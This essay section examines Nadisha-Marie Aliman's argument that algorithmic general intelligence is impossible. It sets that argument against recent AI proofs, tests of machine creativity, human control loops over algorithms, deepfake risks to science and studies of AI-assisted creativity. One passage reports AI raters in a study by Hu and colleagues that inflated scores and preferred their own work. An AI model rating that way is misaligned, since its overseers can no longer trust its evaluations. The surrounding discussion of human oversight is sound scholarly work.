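In 2020, then, Aliman and her colleagues held that an artificial creator of explanations must be possible. Four years later Aliman, in *Acentric Intelligence*, maintained that an algorithmic general intelligence is impossible. She writes of explanatory blockchains, by which she means theories set out as ordered blocks of explanation (no cryptocurrency is involved), and borrows the rest of her vocabulary from cosmology. The history of astronomy offers an example of each term:

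| Aliman's term | Meaning | Example | What algorithms can do, in her view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic matter | The best known theories and known open questions | Newton's theory of gravity | Repeat it quickly and reliably |
| Epistemic dark matter | New information, still hidden, that fits known theories | The position of Neptune before anyone had seen it | Find it quickly, but less reliably |
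| Epistemic dark energy | New information that conflicts with known theories | The unexplained part of Mercury's orbital drift | Generate it quickly, but less reliably |
| Epistemic tunnelling | An unpredictable step to a new explanatory paradigm | Einstein's general relativity | Nothing reliable |

Her argument has four main steps:

1. An experiment can make trouble for a theory, but only a better explanation can refute it. Test scores therefore cannot show that a system is superintelligent. It would have to create new and better explanations.
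2. Something that understands a certain number of new explanations of the universe cannot reliably build something that understands more of them.
3. So no civilisation can reliably build anything superintelligent relative to itself, and no algorithm that it builds can reliably improve itself to that level.
4. New paradigms come from consciousness, by a process that is not algorithmic. An algorithmic general intelligence is therefore impossible as well.

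The second step is a postulate, and the word "reliably" weakens it considerably because it allows that someone might build a greater intelligence by luck. Samuel Alexander proved a related result from explicit assumptions in the 2020 proceedings. If a truthful AGI creates another AGI alone, and knows the new AGI's code and that the new AGI is truthful, then the creator must be more intelligent by a certain mathematical measure. Alexander notes that this would not apply if two AGIs each wrote part of the code and kept it secret from the other. His result depends on what the creator knows, so it does not cover developers who cannot tell whether their system is truthful.

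The claim about general intelligence depends on the fourth step, where Aliman and Deutsch disagree most. Deutsch argues that brains are physical and that a universal computer could simulate any physical process. In Joseph Noel Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, he concludes that some program must meet the criteria for an AGI. His argument proves that the program exists but doesn't help anyone find it. Aliman has to deny that a computer could simulate everything relevant in a brain. She argues that if people were algorithms, they would be parts of a larger, incomprehensible algorithm, which would make rationality impossible and science self-defeating.

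That does not follow, since a pocket calculator is entirely algorithmic and its sums are still correct. New ideas could also be unpredictable and still come from an algorithm, because there is no general method for working out in advance what a program will do. Deutsch can therefore hold both that nobody can foresee a discovery and that a program could make it.

A further argument, from Aliman's *Epistemic Zeno-Effect*, is that faster computing could even hinder the discovery of a new paradigm. The paper compares the search for one to the quantum Zeno effect, in which very frequent measurement keeps a quantum system from changing. On this view, sampling the universe faster and faster would likewise leave nothing new to find. But a faster processor does not measure the whole universe more often. It may only work through more candidate theories in the same time.

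Her idea of a good theory changed too. Deutsch looks for explanations that are hard to vary, meaning that changing their parts would spoil them. Aliman now follows Danny Frederick, a philosopher in Popper's tradition, in holding that science cannot approach the truth or justify its theories, but can only replace one explanation with a better one, by criteria that people agree on and may revise. Her examples include boldness, simplicity and containing more statements about what is impossible. The last favours her own theory, which consists largely of such statements.

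In *The Supercomplexity Puzzle*, also from 2024, Aliman adds that even what people take to be the laws of nature can change. This weakens the principle from which she and her colleagues inferred in 2020 that an artificial Type II system must be possible. She still allows that a non-algorithmic general intelligence could be built "from scratch", but thinks this is at least as hard as building a new universe.

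### Proofs and explanations

AI systems have since made discoveries that many people would call creative. In May 2026 AI disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős that had been open for 80 years, according to De Toffoli and Duede in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician affiliated with Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. He had developed it with Claude in about six weeks, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). A proof checker, a program that tests every logical step, has confirmed the proof.

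These results probably do not count as tunnelling in Aliman's later scheme. A theorem follows from axioms that mathematicians already accept, so she can class even a surprising one as hidden information consistent with known theory. The exception would be a proof that also supplied a new explanation.

Some proofs explain more than others. The sum of the first few odd numbers is always a square; for example, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. A reader can verify this by checking that each addition leads from one square to the next, but can see why it happens by laying out counters and adding each odd number as an L-shaped border around the previous square. De Toffoli and Duede make a similar distinction between formal proofs, which a machine can check, and intelligible ones, whose ideas mathematicians can grasp and share. Alpöge's proof first appeared as about 17 million lines of computer code. According to VentureBeat,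 Luke Sernau and collaborators have already produced a version of about 76,000 lines, and readable accounts are beginning to appear.

Machine proofs therefore need not be unintelligible, but even a readable proof may explain little. A counterexample can show that a conjecture is false without giving much insight into why.

The proofs do count against a different part of Aliman's theory, the trade-off between speed and reliability when algorithms look for hidden information. A model can propose proofs quickly while a proof checker rejects the bad ones, so mathematicians get both speed and reliability. But the checker cannot verify that the formal statement means what people think it does. VentureBeat reports that when Anthropic released a proof that two classes of algebraic problems, VP and VNP, differ, it noted in its paper that only AI readers had judged whether the formal and informal statements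 matched.

Outside mathematics there is often no such checker. Collins, in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, argues that computers can discover things in closed domains, where people already agree on the data and the rules, but not where scientists must still decide what counts as data. In the 1980s a program called BACON seemed to rediscover Kepler's laws of planetary motion, but its programmers had given it data that already fitted them. Collins's limit resembles Aliman's but doesn't rely on consciousness. When asked whether anyone can build a machine that fully mimics human intelligence, he answers "Not yet". He thinks that intelligence belongs to groups of people who share a language, so a machine that really joined a scientific community might acquire it.

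A physics result from November 2026 lies near Collins's boundary. Physicists have struggled for decades to define the Standard Model, their theory of the known particles, on a grid of separate points in space and time. VentureBeat reports that the physicist Nathaniel Craig, a visiting scientist at OpenAI, supplied a strategy and that the company's model GPT-6 Astra led the detailed proof work. Craig called the outcome "far more an answer in principle than an answer in practice". Because a person chose the problem and the strategy, the result is little evidence that the model could have invented either.

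A more direct test of invention would give a model a problem that people had recently solved in a new way, without showing it their solution. If the model succeeded in a field where scientists still disagree about what counts as data, that would be evidence against Collins's limit. Failure would be weak evidence that models cannot invent, since most people would fail too.

### What would count as passing

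Aliman describes how someone could challenge her claim. Developers would first have to disclose all their software and hardware and explain how their algorithm works and why it can reach new paradigms. Volunteers from across civilisation would then judge the algorithm on several consecutive tasks, each requiring a new paradigm. She suggests drawing the tasks from scales that astronomers use to rank hypothetical alien civilisations. Civilisations in the top class of one scale can create a baby universe in a laboratory.

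A general intelligence could easily fail this test, as Einstein would have. The standard is also uneven, because Aliman counts people as reliable at tunnelling however long they take, but requires the algorithm to succeed repeatedly and faster than humanity. She intends the test for claims of superintelligence, where a demanding standard is reasonable, but failing it would not show whether an algorithm could think as well as one person.

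A machine could pass the test in principle, but the judges would have a lot of freedom. They could attribute any success to hidden information in the training data, and they set the criteria for a better explanation themselves. Even a clear success would only be a problem for the theory until someone supplied a better theory.

Deutsch has accepted a simpler test, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed to him at an event in Berlin in September 2025, according to TelecomLive's *'Would that be enough to convince you'*. Altman asked whether Deutsch would be convinced if a future model, GPT-8, solved quantum gravity and could explain why it had chosen that problem and how it had solved it. Deutsch agreed that he would. His reason, given in The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, is that human thinking "is primarily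 about choosing motivations", not turning prompts into output.

An apparent candidate appeared fourteen months later, when the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, who also works for OpenAI, posted an 83-page theory of quantum gravity that he had developed with GPT-6 Astra. Faisal (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Helped Write a Quantum Gravity Theory*, reports that the model helped with several calculations and proofs. Physicists disagree about whether the theory works. Even if it is right, it would not meet Deutsch's condition, because a person chose the problem.

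Häggström (2026), in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, complains that people who deny AI creativity keep changing their criteria. Days after news of the Riemann proof, a fellow researcher told him that AI was not creative because it had never posed a question as good as the Riemann hypothesis. The complaint is fair against anyone who thought of that requirement only after the proof. But Deutsch had asked a year earlier that machines choose their own problems, and a machine could meet that condition.

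## People and algorithms as partners in creating knowledge

Aliman claims that algorithms cannot reliably reach new paradigms, but this leaves them plenty of other work. In her division of labour, they repeat known theories and search quickly but less reliably. People check the results and create new explanations, though nobody can predict how long an explanation will take to create.

This partnership grew out of ACA. In *Immoral programming*, Aliman and Kester (2022) took most of the original proposals for people and adapted them to language models. For example, a model might stimulate divergent thinking by suggesting solutions, which a scientist then criticises before prompting it again. Another idea is to train two models on papers from different disciplines and have one learn to surprise the other. The two aims of ACA then support each other, since the model gives the scientist material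 and the scientist's preferences improve the model. They present these ideas as "design fictions", stories about what scientists could already have done, and did not test any of them.

### The control loop

In *AI-Related Misdirection Awareness In AIVR*, Aliman and Kester use "cyborgnet" for any unit that joins someone who can create explanations with something that cannot. A person with a stone tool and a scientist with a chatbot are both cyborgnets. A cyborgnetic control loop is a cyborgnet in which at least one person controls the fast, less reliable output of an algorithm. Aliman wants such a loop around each algorithmic search tool in a safety-critical system, so one supervisor at the end of a long automated chain would not be enough.

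Suppose a nurse who runs a hospital ward wants to know why patients keep falling at night. She chooses the question and asks a language model for the known causes. It lists sedatives, low blood pressure and poor lighting. Here the model is repeating known theory, a task in which Aliman expects few errors. If the model gets the safe dose of a sedative wrong, the ward's pharmacist can catch the mistake by checking a reference book.

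An algorithm then searches three years of records and finds that recorded falls cluster around seven in the morning, soon after patients take their blood pressure tablets. The pattern fits known theory, but the times are wrong. The nurse knows that night staff write up incidents at the end of their shift, so seven o'clock is when they recorded the falls. She can catch this error because she knows how staff write the records, which the records don't show. If the hospital had let the algorithm reschedule the tablets on its own, the error would have affected patients' treatment.

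Next she asks for ideas that contradict what the ward believes. Most are useless, but one is that patients on sedatives fall less often than others, and the charts confirm it. She eventually thinks of an explanation: a cleaner polishes the corridor at three in the morning, and the noise wakes the unsedated patients, who get up half awake in the dark and fall. Her explanation could be wrong too. To find out, the ward has to move the polishing to the afternoon and see whether falls decrease.

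A current language model could well have suggested the polishing machine itself. Aliman and Kester allow for something like this, since they see no reason to reject ideas that people "interpret" from a model's output. On their account, the text becomes an explanation only when a person understands and criticises it. That makes their division of labour hard to refute with everyday cases, because they can credit the person with any explanation a model produces. The practical advice holds whoever gets the credit, since someone still had to know about the shift change.

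### Over-reliance and epistemic security

Aliman wants people to stay involved in creating knowledge because she considers over-reliance on algorithms, combined with weakened epistemic agency, one of the biggest existential risks. Epistemic agency is people's experience of being able to contribute to knowledge themselves. She fears that people who lose it become less open-minded and therefore less likely to reach new paradigms, which she thinks only people can reach.

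In *Epistemic Doom In The Deepfake Era*, Aliman also describes a more direct danger. An algorithm that is much faster than people and only slightly less reliable can overwhelm their ability to evaluate what it does. Suppose it approves 20,000 prescriptions a day and gets 2% wrong. That is 400 errors, and a pharmacist who can recheck 200 a day will see about four of them. This can happen without superintelligence, and the argument holds whatever one thinks about consciousness. Her ranking of the risk is harder to assess because she doesn't estimate its probability. She thinks the damage is still reversible but will not always be.

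Over-reliance is one threat to what Aliman calls epistemic security, which her own project, the SriShriNet Institute, defines as reducing harm to the processes by which people create and transmit knowledge. Another threat is deepfakes, AI-made imitations of real recordings, images or documents. *Immoral programming* is mostly about deepfake text in science. An attacker could submit invented data, whole papers or peer reviews. In one experiment that Aliman and Kester describe, Ranade and colleagues used a version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to write false reports of cyber threats. Cybersecurity experts labelled most of them as true. Deepfakes also make it easier to dismiss genuine work, since a reviewer can always object that a machine probably wrote it.

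Aliman and Kester's *VR, Deepfakes and Epistemic Security* (2022) proposes two defences, training people in virtual reality with deepfakes in a controlled setting and using AI to help defenders imagine attacks. Aliman and Kester later sketched a training game with two virtual rooms. A human scientist works with two AI assistants in one room, and an AI takes the scientist's place in the other. A player must work out which room holds the human, and the scientist's best strategy is to create something new on the spot.

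For science, Aliman and Kester recommend judging a text by its explanations and ignoring who or what wrote it. This is sensible for theories, since a good argument is no worse for coming from a machine, but it works badly for data. A table of blood pressure readings looks the same whether or not anyone measured a patient, and an invented table can support a good explanation. Aliman and Kester also suggest that journals assess a research plan before the results are known, which removes one motive for inventing results. But an attacker could submit an excellent plan and then make up the data, so editors would still need to know where the data came from.

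### What AI assistance does to people's ideas

Other researchers have tested parts of the partnership, mostly with brainstorming tasks. Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues (2026) reviewed this work in *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* and concluded that AI assistance usually makes one person's ideas more novel but a group's ideas more alike. In an experiment by Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, people invented a toy using a brick and a fan. All the ideas developed without help were unique, but 94% of those developed with ChatGPT overlapped with others, and nine people independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

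This matters for Aliman's purpose because requisite variety calls for many different responses. If a thousand defenders all get the same cleverer idea, one new kind of attack can defeat them all. Youngblood and colleagues attribute the overlap to everyone using the same model. In one of the experiments they review, each person's ideas were as varied with ChatGPT as with another tool, but the range of ideas across the group was narrower.

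AI ideas can also make a group's ideas more diverse. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2025), Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues asked more than 800 volunteers for creative uses of objects such as a tyre or a shoe. Before answering, participants saw ideas from earlier participants, in some conditions mixed with a few or many from ChatGPT. Their answers then became examples for later participants. Seeing many AI ideas did not change individual creativity, but it increased both the diversity of the group's ideas and the rate at which that diversity grew.

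The results probably differ because of how people used the AI's ideas. In the toy experiment, they developed ideas with the model. In the larger one, they only read its suggestions before writing their own. Those suggestions brought outside material to a chain of people who were otherwise reading only one another's ideas. This is mildly encouraging for Aliman, since her loop also leaves the explanation to the person. But the larger study used ChatGPT-3.5, and an automatic classifier scored the answers only for originality.

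Skill still helps when an AI carries out the work. Eisenmann, Karjus and colleagues (2025), in *Expertise Elevates AI Usage*, compared 50 professional artists with 49 laypeople of similar education. Both groups wrote short prompts for an image generator, first to copy a picture and then to depart from it as far as possible. The artists did slightly better at both. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, their copies scored about 0.03 higher than the laypeople's, and their creative images were about 0.02 further from the original. The creative task was scored only on distance from the original, not on the quality of the image.

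Researchers know less about what people can do once the assistant is gone. Youngblood and colleagues describe a discouraging result from Vicente and Matute, in which people who had worked with a systematically biased classifier kept making its mistakes without it. They also describe an encouraging result from Brinkmann and colleagues, who placed three AI agents in the first generation of a problem-solving experiment. The agents had found a counterintuitive strategy that only one in 600 people discovered alone. The strategy spread to the human participants and lasted for four more generations that included no AI.

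So people keep what they learn from a machine, good or bad. Neither experiment measured whether long use of AI weakens people's ability to come up with explanations unaided, which is the loss Aliman fears. To find out, researchers would have to test scientists or students without AI, give half of them an assistant for a year, and then test everyone without AI again.

### Whether people can check the output

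If people tend to accept fluent text, having a person check a machine's output may provide reassurance but little protection. The cybersecurity experts who believed GPT-2's reports were the kind of people a hospital or a bank would ask to do the checking. A checker can also start to make the machine's errors. In an experiment by Glickman and Sharot that Youngblood and colleagues review, people's judgements were slightly biased to one side, at 53%. A network trained on those judgements was more biased, at 65%, and new participants who worked with it moved from 50% to 61%. The bias did not grow in a chain made up only of people.

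There is even some evidence that checking is the wrong job to give people. Hu and colleagues had people and models take turns building software. According to Youngblood and colleagues, the AI raters inflated scores and preferred their own work. Yet replacing a human selector with an AI one did not worsen the results as long as a person still wrote the instructions. Eisenmann and colleagues also found that artists were no better than laypeople at picking the best of four images, though the four were usually very similar.

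The best reply is that people check much better when they have something to check against. The nurse caught the false pattern because she knew a fact about the ward that the algorithm lacked, not because she read the report more carefully. A loop therefore needs people who have independent knowledge or the means to run a test, and enough time to use them. In the prescription example, the algorithm would have to wait for the pharmacist in dangerous cases, which would make it slower. An organisation can also measure how good its checkers are. Aliman and Kester suggest slipping model-written papers into the submission process, much as security teams attack their own networks to find weaknesses. If reviewers miss most of the planted papers, the journal knows that its review process has a problem.

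### Whether the human part will shrink

The loop is based on the assumption that people are slower than algorithms but more reliable. That may stop being true for more and more tasks. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues, 2026) found that ChatGPT-4o was already more original than the less creative of 81 students, though less original than the more creative ones. Much stronger models have appeared since.

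In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested something closer to real research. They wrote eight open-ended problems in AI development and recruited 24 experts, at least two per problem. Each participant, human or AI, proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone. The budget was 40 hours on one high-end chip. Jaffe and Sherburn then compared how much computing time the participants needed to reach the same score. If the best expert on a problem took 40 hours and a model took 20, the model was twice as efficient.

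The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It also cost about a thirtieth as much per run. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months. Their final scores have improved more slowly, doubling about every 15 months.

This is a serious problem for a division of labour that gives people the slow, dependable thinking. Choosing an experiment and drawing a conclusion from it takes more than repeating known theory. Aliman can answer that none of the problems required a new paradigm, but most research doesn't require one either. Even if she is right about paradigms, people could lose most of the ordinary work, and with it the practice they need to be competent to check anything. Youngblood and colleagues raise a similar worry about trainees who use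 AI to skip the tasks that build expertise.

There are better replies than the one about paradigms. Jaffe and Sherburn fixed the problems in advance, so the models did not have to decide what was worth studying. They also chose tasks with quick feedback and easily verified results, which a question about preventing a rare catastrophe lacks. And the experts could not use AI to design or interpret their experiments, so the study compared people alone with models alone and did not directly test the two working together.

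Groups that mix people and models have sometimes done better than groups of only people or only models. They did so in a collective search task by Li and colleagues, which Youngblood and colleagues review, where people and models took turns. People explored widely, while models working without people settled on one strategy in 99% of rounds. The mixed groups' advantage depends on people and models searching differently, and it could disappear as models improve. Adding a third group to TasteVal, in which experts work with Opus 5.5, would show whether a person still adds anything to the best model or mostly slows it down.

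### A different kind of partnership

Youngblood and colleagues treat creativity as a property of whole populations of people and algorithms. They propose that researchers vary the proportion of people to algorithms, how they are connected and how they divide the work, to see which mixtures preserve diversity. Under this proposal, a machine could take any role it does well. For example, simple bots that add a little random noise have helped groups of people get out of dead ends in a coordination game.

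Aliman assigns the roles in advance, according to what she thinks each partner is. In her view, only people explain, so every safety-critical unit needs a person, however well the algorithm scores. She wants protection against attackers and against people's own passivity, while Youngblood and colleagues mainly want a varied culture. The two approaches would conflict if an experiment found that a group did better with an AI as its only checker. Youngblood and colleagues could adopt that arrangement, but Aliman would keep the person. The case for keeping the person would be strongest where a rare error could be catastrophic and the experiment had been too short to include such an error.
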